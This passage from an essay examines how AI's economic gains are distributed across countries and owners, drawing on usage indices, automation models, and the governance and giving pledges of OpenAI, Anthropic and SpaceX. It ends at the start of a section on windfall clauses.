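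Forsal's *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe?* reports that in these figures, someone who visited any of 19 tools once counts the same as a daily user, and that Microsoft's "North" includes the Emirates and Singapore. Microsoft bases the estimates on usage data from its own platforms, adjusted for differences in devices, internet access and population. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that coverage is weak in Russia, Iran and parts of China. Official Chinese statistics have put use in China well above Microsoft's 16.4%. China's population is so large that correcting its figure alone could shrink the gap considerably.

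Internet access explains part of the gap. Microsoft reports that 90.1% of people in the North have it, compared with 65.7% in the South. If access in the South had matched the North's, and the people newly online had taken up AI at the same rate as those already online, AI use there would have been about 21% in the first quarter instead of 15.4%, closing roughly half the gap. That estimate is probably too high, because the last people to get online tend to be poorer and less educated. Only 48% of people in the South have basic digital skills, compared with 70% in the North. Language matters too. According to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, countries such as Malawi and Laos, whose main languages have little digital text, use AI less than their incomes and internet access would predict.

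Anthropic's usage index divides a country's share of all use of its chatbot Claude by the country's share of the world's working-age population, so a country with 1% of that population and 2% of the use scores 2. El Observador's *Uruguay lidera América Latina en uso per cápita de Claude* reports June 2026 scores of 6.40 for Australia, 0.96 for Brazil, 0.63 for Mexico and 0.14 for Haiti. Use per working-age person is therefore about 46 times as high in Australia as in Haiti.

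A programmer who works with Claude all day can outweigh hundreds of people who ask it an occasional question, so this index shows larger differences than a count of users would. It also leaves out use of rival products. The scores are relative and would stay the same if use doubled in every country, so Haiti's low score doesn't mean Haitians are using Claude less than before. India is one of the five countries that use Claude most in total, but Anthropic gave it a score of only 0.27 in September 2025.

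Use per person is becoming more equal across US states, and Anthropic calculated in January 2026 that it could be equal in two to five years if the trend continued. Anthropic found no such convergence between countries, where use is still higher where income per person is higher. This correlation doesn't show that higher income would by itself increase use.

Computing power is more concentrated than use. A 2025 study by the research institute Epoch AI found that, of the AI supercomputer performance it could trace, about 75% was in the United States and 15% in China. The study covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's total, so the true shares could be quite different. A computer's location is also a poor guide to who benefits from it, since a student in Nairobi can use a chatbot that runs in Virginia. Location matters more for which government can tax the business or cut off the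 service.

### Users, workers and owners

People can gain from AI as users, buyers, workers or owners. A user gains the difference between what a service is worth to her and what she pays for it. If a shopkeeper in Kampala would pay $10 a month for a chatbot she gets free, she gains $10 a month. Buyers gain when a company uses AI to make other products more cheaply. Workers gain if AI raises demand for their work and lose if it replaces them. Owners receive the profits, whether they own the AI company, the data centre or a bank that needs fewer clerks.

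Users benefit where they live, wages depend on where the jobs are, and profits go to the shareholders' countries. Ireland can therefore use more AI per person than the United States and still receive a much smaller share of the profits. The Microsoft and Anthropic figures cover only users, and they measure activity rather than benefit, so someone who tries a chatbot once and finds it useless still counts as a user.

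### How much innovators have kept

The most encouraging evidence for leaving the distribution of AI's benefits to markets comes from the economist William Nordhaus. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), he estimated that innovators in the United States kept only about 2.2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. Nearly all the rest went to buyers through lower prices and better products.

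He estimated that innovators captured about 7% of the value at first, and that this profit then shrank by about 20% a year as others caught up. For example, if a new process cuts the cost of making a lamp from $10 to $6 and the inventor keeps 7% of the $4 saving, she makes 28 cents a lamp and buyers pay $6.28. Her profit falls to about 9 cents after five years and 3 cents after ten, while the $4 saving continues, so nearly all of the saving goes to people who buy lamps.

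Some evidence suggests that AI will follow this pattern. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens (pieces of words) in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's permission, and Heute reports that Microsoft expects such models to make AI easier to access. Open-weight models also limit what other companies can charge, because customers will pay only for the advantage that a commercial model has over a free one.

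However, few companies can afford to build the best models. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, argue that high training costs and the ease of running more copies of a finished model favour a handful of suppliers and could produce natural monopolies. They also suspect that AI companies now charge low prices to grow quickly. If so, today's prices are poor evidence of what a dominant supplier would charge later.

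Suppose a firm pays an accountant $50,000 a year, and an AI system could do the same work for $500 in running costs. If the firm switches, the accountant loses her job whether or not AI suppliers compete. If several suppliers compete, the price falls towards $500, and the firm and its customers keep most of the saving. A single supplier could charge $49,000, leaving the firm with a gain of only $1,000 and the supplier with $48,500 before development costs.

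Nordhaus's pattern will probably hold for any ability that several companies can match, but it may fail for the most advanced systems if one company stays ahead. Even if it holds completely, it doesn't show that everyone benefits, because the gains went to people in proportion to what they bought and he studied only the United States. His 2.2% figure also leaves out the ordinary return on capital, such as the rent on a factory or a data centre, so most of an economy's income could still go to people who own machines even if innovators kept almost nothing.

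### When AI replaces what poor countries sell

Korinek and Stiglitz, whose warning Gabriel and Kasirzadeh quote, give three reasons for it in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021). Many poor countries grew richer by selling goods made by low-paid workers, and AI and robots could make those workers unnecessary. Some new technologies also need less raw material, which would hurt countries that export it. Markets in which the leading company takes most of the sales favour the few countries where such companies are based.

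Suppose a factory in Dhaka delivers a shirt to Ohio for $5, of which the seamstress gets $2, and making the same shirt in an automated factory in Ohio costs $8. If AI lowers the automated cost to $4, buyers in Ohio save $1 a shirt and the seamstress loses her $2. She can look for other work, but if many factories close at once, wages for other work will fall too. When the winners and losers live in one country, its government can tax the winners to compensate the losers, but Bangladesh can't tax shoppers in Ohio.

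This result assumes that AI reduces the need for the labour and materials that poor countries sell. A diagnostic system that lets a nurse in rural Malawi treat more patients has the opposite effect, because it makes her work more valuable. Much of the work in poor countries is also physical, such as planting rice, which software alone cannot do. Chatbots are probably a greater threat to a call-centre worker in Manila than to a farmer in Malawi. The farmer could still lose indirectly if displaced city workers compete with him for land or jobs.

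### Three degrees of automation

Growiec and colleagues reviewed policies for redistributing AI's gains and first asked what would happen without any. In their model, production needs physical capital, which includes computer chips and robots, and cognitive work, which people or AI can do. The crucial question is how well AI can substitute for people. If both are equally important, the total cognitive input is

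*S* = (½*H*ᵂ + ½*A*ᵂ)^(1/*w*), with *W* = *w*

where *H* is the amount of human cognitive work, *A* is the amount of AI, and *w* measures how easily one replaces the other. When *w* is below zero, each needs the other. When it is above zero, AI can do the work alone.

With one unit of human work and 99 units of AI, the total is only 1.98 if *w* is −1, because the shortage of human work limits output. If each input is paid according to its contribution, people then receive 99% of what the economy pays for cognitive work. If *w* is 1, the amount of AI is the same but people are needed less, so the total is 50 and people receive 1%.

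In the first scenario, AI is a tool and *w* is below zero. AI raises output, but people remain the scarce input and keep earning most of the income from cognitive work. Inequality increases at first because few people own AI companies, then falls back towards its earlier level.

In the second scenario, AI fully automates some essential tasks but can't do others. People move into the remaining tasks, which become the bottleneck and pay well. Inequality may rise for longer than in the first scenario, but Growiec and colleagues expect it to fall eventually in both. A worker whose whole job AI can do earns no more than the AI costs to run, unless she can switch to other work. The speed of the adjustment therefore matters a great deal to, for example, a translator who is already 55.

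In September 2026, Anthropic's economists published a model of the US economy with three scenarios for 2030, which are not forecasts (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic's Misuse Dossier And 2030 Economic Model*, 2026). In the modest scenario, output is 1.6% higher than it would have been without AI, and unemployment hardly changes. In the extreme scenario, AI automates about half of all cognitive work. Business Today's *What AI economy looks like?* reports that Anthropic thinks this would probably require self-improving AI and very rapid adoption.

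Workers receive 60% of output at the start of the model. The table applies the published results to an economy that would have produced $100 without AI.

| Scenario for 2030 | Output | To workers | To owners of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | $100.00 | $60.00 | $40.00 |
| Substantial | $108.30 | $60.80 | $47.50 |
| Extreme | $132.40 | $59.80 | $72.60 |

In the extreme scenario, the economy is about a third larger, but workers as a group get none of the increase. Wages for cognitive work are 11.5% lower than they would have been, wages for other work are 33.6% higher, and 11.9% of the workforce is unemployed. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* emphasizes that wages are flat or rising unless growth is faster than anything in economic history. That is true of the milder scenarios, but even in the substantial scenario, about 90% of the extra output goes to capital.

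These figures are based on the assumption that when AI fully automates a task, everything employers used to pay people for it goes to capital. If competition forced AI prices down, some of that money would instead reach buyers, including the workers. The model also covers only the United States, so it doesn't show what happens to a country that has displaced workers but none of the capital.

In the third scenario of Growiec and colleagues, AI can do every essential task. Human work then earns a vanishing share of income. More surprisingly, AI software does too, because anyone with the hardware can run more copies of it. Physical capital, such as chips and robots, becomes the scarce input, and its share of income approaches 100%. Nordhaus could therefore be right that innovators capture only a small share of the gains, even if most people also gain little.

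This result follows from assuming that AI can replace people in every essential task and that software is of little use without more machines. Growiec and colleagues don't specify a market structure, so their model can't show how much a monopolist would add to the concentration. The model also describes shares of output rather than amounts. If output grew twentyfold while the workers' share fell from 60% to 6%, they would still earn twice as much as before.

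The model has a separate term for the part of capital and AI that foreigners own. Their profits leave the country, so its measured inequality can be lower than if a few of its own citizens had received them. A country where everyone is equally excluded from the gains has low inequality, so low inequality within countries doesn't show that the gains are shared between them.

### When people live off what they own

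In their 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel consider what full automation would do over generations. In the past, when people accumulated machines, labour became scarcer relative to capital and wages rose, so even people who owned nothing gained from other people's saving. If machines can do all the work, this stops, and wealth concentrates among those who start with the most capital, save the largest share of their income and find the best investments.

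In a simple example, one family has $100,000, another has $10 million, and neither earns wages. Both get a 5% return on their wealth each year. The first family needs its whole $5,000 return to live on, so its wealth never grows. The second spends 1% of its wealth each year, starting at $100,000, and reinvests the rest of its return. After 30 years, it will have about $32.4 million, or 324 times as much as the first family, up from 100 times.

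Ownership is already very unequal. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues cite Trammell and Patel's figures for the United States of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for shares in listed companies. If capital earns nearly all income, the distribution of income will come to resemble that of wealth. The effect could be harsher between countries, since a country with many workers and little capital would have almost nothing to sell.

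The argument depends mainly on the assumption that human labour stops being necessary. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who regard AI as a "normal technology", would reject that assumption because they expect AI to spread slowly and people to stay in control of it. People may also go on paying for some work because a human does it. Few parents want a robot to bring up their child, however capable it is, and sports fans pay to watch humans compete. This preference could preserve many jobs, but they would depend on what the owners of capital chose to spend on them, and most of those owners live in rich countries.

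Another objection is that wealth need not stay concentrated. Heirs divide fortunes, and some waste them or give them away. Pension funds give ordinary workers in rich countries a stake in companies, and governments can tax capital. Each of these could slow the concentration of wealth in the United States or Norway. Hardly any would help a country whose people have no pension funds and whose government has no AI companies to tax. So the essay's prediction seems less certain for inequality within rich countries than between rich countries and poor ones.

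### When ordinary markets would be enough

The models differ less than their conclusions suggest, because each assumes a different amount of automation. Markets can spread the benefits of AI widely as long as people remain essential to production, suppliers compete so that savings reach buyers, and people have enough internet access and schooling to use AI. A schoolteacher in Accra would then get better and cheaper tools even if the companies selling them did not intend to share the benefits. Growiec and colleagues note that AI's economic effects have so far been small outside a few uses such as coding, which is closest to their first scenario.

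Partial automation is riskier for poor countries than for rich ones. Whether a country gains depends on whether AI replaces what the country sells or what it buys. India, for example, could lose income from software services and gain from cheaper medical care, but the losses and gains would often go to different people. Cheap AI would not fix this on its own, because the low price that helps users also takes work from the people who used to do the job.

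Under full automation, competition would no longer be enough to spread AI's benefits widely. It can drive the price of AI down to the cost of the chips and electricity, but somebody still owns the chips and power stations, and a person with no wage and no capital can't buy even very cheap goods. Markets would then deliver broad benefit only if ownership of capital were already widespread, which it is not. The two billion people without an internet connection are badly placed in every scenario because they have the least access to AI and probably own almost none of the capital.

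## What OpenAI and Anthropic promised humanity and what they did

If AI does most paid work, people's incomes will depend largely on who owns the AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised in legal documents to benefit humanity, and both are now so valuable that keeping the promise could cost their owners a great deal. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the offer price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion including shares that employees and others have a right to receive. Trading opened at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at around $2 trillion.

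### Who was to receive OpenAI's profits

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, so it had no owners. Its donors could not expect a return, and any surplus had to serve its charitable purpose.

By 2019 OpenAI wanted more money for computing power than donors would give, so it created a for-profit subsidiary with capped returns. The first investors could get back at most 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors. The nonprofit held the residual claim, the right to whatever was left after everyone else had been paid, so it would receive everything above the caps.

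In October 2025 OpenAI abolished the caps and turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. About 26% of the shares went to the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, about 27% to Microsoft, and 47% to employees and other investors. The foundation also received a right to more shares if the share price is more than ten times as high after 15 years. All shareholders now have a claim, in proportion to their holdings, on what is left after the company meets its other obligations.

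To compare the two arrangements, suppose the caps would have limited investors and employees to $200 billion in total. The figure is invented, and the table leaves out the foundation's right to extra shares.

| Total profit paid out | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% of shares |
|---|---|---|
| $150 billion | $0 | $39 billion |
| $270 billion | $70 billion | $70 billion |
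| $5 trillion | $4.8 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

If OpenAI is moderately successful, the nonprofit gains more from its shares than it would have from the profit caps, but it would have gained far more from the caps if OpenAI builds transformative AI, the outcome its promise to humanity was mainly about. OpenAI could answer that investors would not have funded transformative AI under the caps, and that 26% of a company that succeeds is better than 96% of one that runs out of money. That may be true of new investors, but those who invested before 2025 had already accepted a limit on their returns, and removing that limit gave them a chance at profits they had no right to expect.

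SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026) puts the foundation's stake at $130 billion at the time of the restructuring, which made it one of the largest nonprofits in the world. That is about $16 for each living person. By May 2026, OpenAI was worth $852 billion, and 26% of that would be about $220 billion, though the foundation's percentage falls whenever OpenAI sells new shares to other investors. The foundation's first commitment was $25 billion for curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, neither of which gives any particular person a right to anything.

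### The attorneys general and Musk's lawsuit

In the United States, state attorneys general can take a charity to court if it misuses its assets. Delaware's attorney general had this power over OpenAI because OpenAI was incorporated there, and California's had it because OpenAI had its headquarters there. OpenAI's original plan, from December 2024, would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. OpenAI dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with both offices.

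The attorneys general then agreed not to oppose the restructuring, on several conditions. The foundation appoints the directors of the business and can remove them. The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model. Directors may consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security issues. Not For Private Gain stressed this concession. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before it makes major changes to its governance.

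These powers are real, but nearly the same people sat on both boards when the restructuring took effect, so the foundation's directors would often be overruling themselves. The conditions also focus much more on safety and control than on sharing. For example, they don't set a minimum that must reach people outside the United States. An attorney general represents the public of one state, and California's voters are unlikely to punish theirs for overlooking people in other countries, such as Niger.

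Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it much of its early money, sued in 2024. He argued that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had broken a charitable trust by turning the organization into a business for private gain. According to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*, he wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the 2025 restructuring. SFist puts the damages he sought at $79 billion to $134 billion.

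On 18 May 2026, a nine-person jury rejected Musk's claims in less than two hours, finding that he had sued too late. The time limit was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk said he had understood what OpenAI was becoming only in 2023, but OpenAI's lawyers argued that someone so close to it should have known much earlier. The jury's verdict was advisory, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once. The verdict also ended the claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI break its promise. SFist reports that an antitrust question about how OpenAI and Microsoft raised money remained undecided. Musk announced an appeal.

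The court never decided whether OpenAI broke its promise to humanity. Musk was an unusual plaintiff because he had given money to OpenAI and later founded a rival, xAI. OpenAI's lawyer called the suit a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Even if the lawyer was right about Musk's motives, hardly anyone else had both a possible right to sue and the money to do it. For example, a farmer in Malawi who thought OpenAI had given away something meant for everyone would have had neither.

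### What Anthropic's legal form requires

Anthropic's promise rests on its status as a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. It was never a charity, so it had no charitable assets for an attorney general to protect. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, Anthropic says it must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

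Directors don't have to give each of these equal weight. Under Delaware law, they meet the duty to balance them if they are well informed, have no personal stake in the decision and make a choice that at least some sensible people would approve. Suppose Anthropic has $1 billion to spend and can either make Claude work well in Hausa and offer it free in West Africa, or improve a coding product for banks. Its directors could probably choose either without breaking the law.

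The public benefit corporation form is more useful for protecting directors who want to put the public first. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than advisers thought the company was worth that its directors could hardly refuse, even if they doubted him as an owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have turned him down. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic warns investors it may delay or give up profitable opportunities for the sake of its purpose.

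If directors ignore the balance, only stockholders can sue. Under Delaware law, directors owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit. The stockholders who sue must together own 2% of the company or, if it is listed, shares worth at least $2 million. Before Anthropic listed, they would have needed the 2% stake, worth about $22 billion at the offer price. Now they need only about 24,000 shares. This makes a lawsuit much more realistic, but people who own $2 million of Anthropic stock have a strong interest in its profits and little reason to sue because it neglects Hausa speakers.

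There is also little precedent, since the few other listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. She also thinks people in Silicon Valley are so convinced they are doing good that they may not ask how to measure it.

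### Who chooses Anthropic's directors

Anthropic recognized the problem of enforcement early. When it described its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it explained that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, so it gave a special kind of stock to people with no financial interest in the company. The Trust, which has five trustees, holds a single Class T share. The share pays no dividends and cannot be sold for profit, but it lets the trustees elect some of the board.

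The Trust's power has grown. It chose one of five directors in late 2023, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), citing the certificate of incorporation, reports that by October 2026 the Trust was entitled to choose four of seven, though one of those four seats was vacant. That left six directors, and the chief executive had the right to break a tie.

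The Trust still formally elects a majority of the board after the listing, but Boston 25 News reports that it can freely choose only three directors. Other stockholders elect another three, in a vote that Anthropic's seven co-founders control. The Trust also nominates the seventh director, but it can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, will sit on the committee. Nasdaq normally expects such a committee to be independent but exempts companies with a controlling stockholder, and Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because of the Trust's power over the board.

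If the trustees decided that Anthropic was neglecting its mission and wanted a different chief executive, they couldn't dismiss him themselves. They could replace three directors with people who agree with them, but they would still need a fourth vote, and the founders may be able to stop them from replacing the seventh director. Gadinis concludes that the Trust can hold the company to account only up to a point.

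The founders' power comes from a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters. Their holdings of ordinary shares, as listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, add up to about 1.7 billion, or around 9% of the company fully diluted. The Class F share protects Anthropic from investors who care only about profit, but if the founders lose interest in the mission, outside stockholders cannot outvote them. When most of the founders have gone and the Class F share no longer exists, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which will make a quick takeover of the board difficult.

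The trustees elect their own successors. They include Neil Shah, a global health leader who chairs the Trust; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist who joined in October 2026. They may well take humanity's interests seriously, but the people they are supposed to protect have no part in choosing them. The agreement that governs the Trust is also secret. It presumably lets a large majority of stockholders dissolve the Trust, according to loops, but outsiders cannot check how large that majority must be.

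### The Public Benefit Fund

On 18 October 2026, a month before the listing, Anthropic announced a fund for the public good in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). It committed 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval, and said the board could add another 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value above a baseline. The fund might make large donations to traditional nonprofits or "direct distributions to specific populations", such as workers who lose out to AI. Anthropic has not decided who will receive the money. After the listing, the Associated Press still reported that Anthropic plans to dedicate the 5%.

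At a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, 5% is worth $75 billion to $100 billion. That is enough for a one-time payment of about $9 to $12 to everyone in the world, or about $220 to $290 to every US resident. If the fund kept its capital and spent 4% a year, it could pay everyone in the world between 37 and 49 cents annually.

The fund could do much more for a smaller group. With $75 billion, it could pay $10,000 to each of 7.5 million displaced workers. Or it could pay about $90 to each of the roughly 800 million people who live on less than $3 a day, which is at least a month's income for them. The choice of recipients matters more than whether Anthropic's valuation is $1.5 trillion or $2 trillion.

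Focusing on displaced workers would probably send much of the money to rich countries. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* quotes an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI will improve, degrade or eliminate about 40% of jobs worldwide, but as many as 60% in advanced economies. Replacing lost wages also costs more where wages are high. Someone who judges by need would probably begin with people who were poor before AI arrived, though a displaced accountant in Chicago may also deserve help.

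The possible additions are hard to value because Anthropic has not published the baseline or explained how it will count the increases. Suppose the baseline is $1.5 trillion and the company grows to $3 trillion. If each step is 50% of the baseline, Anthropic has reached two steps, and the fund could hold 9% of the shares. If each step is 50% above the last, it has reached only the first, at $2.25 trillion, and the fund could hold 7%, which is worth $60 billion less. The board can also decline to add anything. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* points out that the company hasn't specified a ceiling, a timetable for payments or how it will govern the fund. Anthropic has promised more details in the coming months, along with a report on its progress towards its mission.

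The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns. A donor who gives shares to an independent charity gives up control of them, but Anthropic keeps control of these shares until the fund gives them away. Unless the forthcoming terms prevent it, a later board could spend very slowly or change the fund's purpose. Anthropic chose this form because it wants to be able to give in different ways. That is a reasonable concern, since an American charity must serve a charitable purpose, and an equal payment to everyone on Earth, including the well-off, might not qualify. But an independent trust with written rules could also make such payments, and Anthropic would find it harder to take the money back.

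The fund also holds shares rather than cash. To sell its whole stake, it would have to find buyers for about as much stock as Anthropic sold to the public in the largest share offering on record, which raised $81.3 billion. The shares could fall sharply in value before the fund sells them. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, and it has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing. The fund's stake also gives people around the world a reason to hope that Anthropic's profits grow, even if those profits come partly at their expense.

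Anthropic's founders have promised more than the company has. They say they will give away 80% of their equity, which WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values at $112 billion at the offer price. Employees can also pledge shares, and Anthropic matches their pledges. Hürriyet Daily News reports that about half of the staff take part. Including the fund, Anthropic puts the total at roughly 20% of its shares, or about $300 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and most large companies have promised nothing comparable.

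Much of this money has been promised but not yet given. The founders and employees choose where their own donations go, and most of them can't sell the bulk of their shares for months. The historian Benjamin Soskis told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Anthropic's existing programmes are much smaller. In one, the company pays people to work for nonprofits and gives at least 400 host organizations $10,000 each, or at least $4 million in total, along with free use of Claude (Fortune, 2026).

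### Two shares for every American child

Musk responded to Anthropic's announcement by recommending that it give the shares directly to the public. In October 2026, he promised to give every child in America one of his own shares in SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Mint's *Trump thanks ‘legendary’ friend Elon Musk for pledging SpaceX shares* put the gift at about $10.5 billion to $10.7 billion. In November, SpaceX pledged a second share per child. According to CBS News' *Elon Musk and SpaceX pledge two shares per U.S. child*, the total is now worth about $18 billion, including more than two million shares from SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell.

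The shares will go into Trump Accounts, investment accounts that the US government has opened for about 70 million children with a Social Security number. SpaceX plans to transfer its share in December 2026. Musk's will follow after mid-June 2027, when he is free to dispose of his stock, according to International Business Times Australia's *Elon Musk Pledges SpaceX Shares To Every Active Trump Account*. Families can't sell the shares for five years. SpaceX has promised shares only to "active" accounts, which a parent or guardian must have claimed, so some children may miss out. The gift also depends on approvals from government bodies and others, according to Sostav's *Илон Маск решил вырастить новое поколение акционеров SpaceX*.

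Two shares are worth about $254 at the November price of just over $127 each. Anthropic's fund could pay each US resident a similar amount, $220 to $290, although the fund is four or five times as large as the SpaceX gift. The gift is only about 1% of SpaceX, but a mother in Ohio can already work out what her daughter should receive and roughly when, which nobody can do for the Anthropic fund.

The gift also openly favors Americans. A child in Toronto or Lagos gets nothing, and sharing the $18 billion among the world's roughly 2.4 billion children would give each $7.50. SpaceX says the gift is meant to give "the next generation of Americans" ownership, so it has not broken a promise to anyone else.

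Some of Anthropic's wealth may also go to American children. Mint's *SpaceX to donate one share each to active Trump Accounts* cites a report that Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's co-founders, plans to donate to the accounts. He may be giving to other causes too, and donors are free to help American children. But his donation would count towards the founders' 80% pledge just as much as one for vaccines for children in Nigeria, so we can't judge how impartial the pledge is from its size.

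### Humanity and America's lead

On the day Anthropic went public, Dario Amodei repeated that the most powerful technology of the age "should be built for the benefit of humankind", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. In its policy statements, Anthropic supports one group of countries, "America and our democratic allies", whose lead it calls tenuous and wants to preserve. To preserve that lead, it asks the US government to tighten export controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them. It also wants to stop rivals from using its models illicitly or training their own systems on its models' answers.

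Anthropic explained its donation to Public First Action, a political group that promotes AI regulation, by saying that one aim of the chip controls is to "keep America ahead of its authoritarian adversaries". The ban on using the Public Benefit Fund's shares for political giving doesn't cover donations like this one, because they come from the company itself. Anthropic's Trust has also appointed Richard Fontaine, who runs an American national security think tank and has worked for the State Department and the National Security Council.

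Anthropic can argue that this policy serves its mission because people everywhere are safer if democracies stay ahead of tyrannical governments. On the day of the listing, Amodei also promised to take "as long as is necessary" to make systems safe. A lead would make that promise easier to keep, because a company that is well ahead can wait without being overtaken.

Critics doubt that the controls will preserve the lead. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, called them a failure in 2025, saying they had encouraged China to develop its own chips. Nvidia loses sales because of the controls, so he is not a neutral judge. But Anthropic also has a commercial reason to support the controls, whether or not they benefit humanity, because they hold back its Chinese competitors.

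The policy also shuts out people who threaten nobody. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so a nurse in Chengdu can't use it to check a drug interaction. The company can't easily sell her a harmless version, because a model that can check her prescription could also help someone else write malicious software. This is a good reason to restrict the technology, but Anthropic could still benefit her in other ways, such as by funding medical research whose results reach everyone.

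Anthropic's treatment of countries that are not rivals is a better test of its impartiality. In October 2026 it announced a 40% discount for American government bodies at every level. It also gives discounts to nonprofits and scientific institutions, and it describes health organizations using Claude against an outbreak of a rare strain of Ebola in the Democratic Republic of Congo. But its stated purpose does not entitle a health ministry in Malawi to the terms an American city gets.

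### Who could hold the companies to their word

Each of these promises gives somebody the power to enforce it, but hardly ever the people who are supposed to benefit.

| Promise | Who should receive something | How much | Who could act if it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's mission | all of humanity | not stated | the foundation's board and two attorneys general |
| Anthropic's purpose | humanity, in the long term | not stated | the Trust, and stockholders with enough shares |
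| Public Benefit Fund | not yet decided | 5% of shares, perhaps more | Anthropic's board |
| Founders' pledge | causes the founders choose | 80% of their equity | mainly the founders |
| SpaceX gift | US children with an active account | two shares each | unclear, but parents can see whether the shares arrive |

OpenAI's case suggests that legal power matters more than the wording of a mission. The mission sentence stayed the same while the nonprofit lost its claim to nearly all of any extreme profit. The nonprofit kept control of the business after two officials who could have sued became involved. They protected what charity law required them to protect, which did not include a fair division of the benefits among the world's people.

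The promises still have value, because a foundation with more than $100 billion and a fund that may soon approach that size can save a great many lives if their directors choose well. OpenAI has also proposed a public wealth fund, but a government would have to create it. For now, a person in Niger depends on the goodwill of a few directors in San Francisco. If they spend the money in California, or don't spend it for 30 years, they will not clearly have broken any promise to her.

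The SpaceX gift shows how much credibility a company can gain by naming recipients. The parents of up to 70 million children will notice if the shares do not arrive, and most of them can vote, complain to a newspaper or stop trusting the company. Anthropic could create similar pressure without favouring Americans, for example by promising $90 to every person below a certain income in ten named countries by a fixed date. It could also put the shares in an independent trust and give those people the right to sue if the trustees withheld the money. Such a promise would leave out billions of people, but the people it covered could enforce it.

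## Schemes for sharing the profits of AI

OpenAI's profit caps would have sent nearly all of any extreme profit to its nonprofit, but OpenAI later abolished them. A windfall clause should be harder to undo. It is a binding contract that an AI firm signs, before it knows whether it will succeed, to give away part of any extremely large profits. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) sets out how such a contract could work.

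"The Windfall Clause" measures a firm's yearly profit as a share of world output, because a sum that looks enormous today could look modest if AI made the economy ten times larger. It treats profits above roughly 1% of world output as a windfall. A firm's payments rise in brackets, like an income tax. In the paper's illustration, a firm owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that.

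World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, so a firm with profits equal to 2% of that would make $2.4 trillion. The firm would owe nothing on the first $120 billion, $10.8 billion on the next $1.08 trillion and $240 billion on the last $1.2 trillion. The total is about $251 billion, or $31 for each of 8 billion people.

| Profit as a share of world output | Profit | Payment | Payment as a share of profit | Payment per living person |
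|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $120 billion | $0 | 0% | $0 |
| 1% | $1.2 trillion | $10.8 billion | 0.9% | $1.35 |
| 2% | $2.4 trillion | $251 billion | 10.5% | $31 |
| 10% | $12 trillion | $2.17 trillion | 18.1% | $271 |

The small payments below the 1% threshold are intended to give the firm practice in paying and to make it harder for the firm to argue later that it never meant to be bound. In 2018 only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to owe anything, and O'Keefe and colleagues found no firm in history whose profits had passed 1% of world output. Payments under the clause depend on profits, not share prices, so a company worth over a trillion dollars would owe nothing in a year when it made a loss.

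### Whether directors may sign

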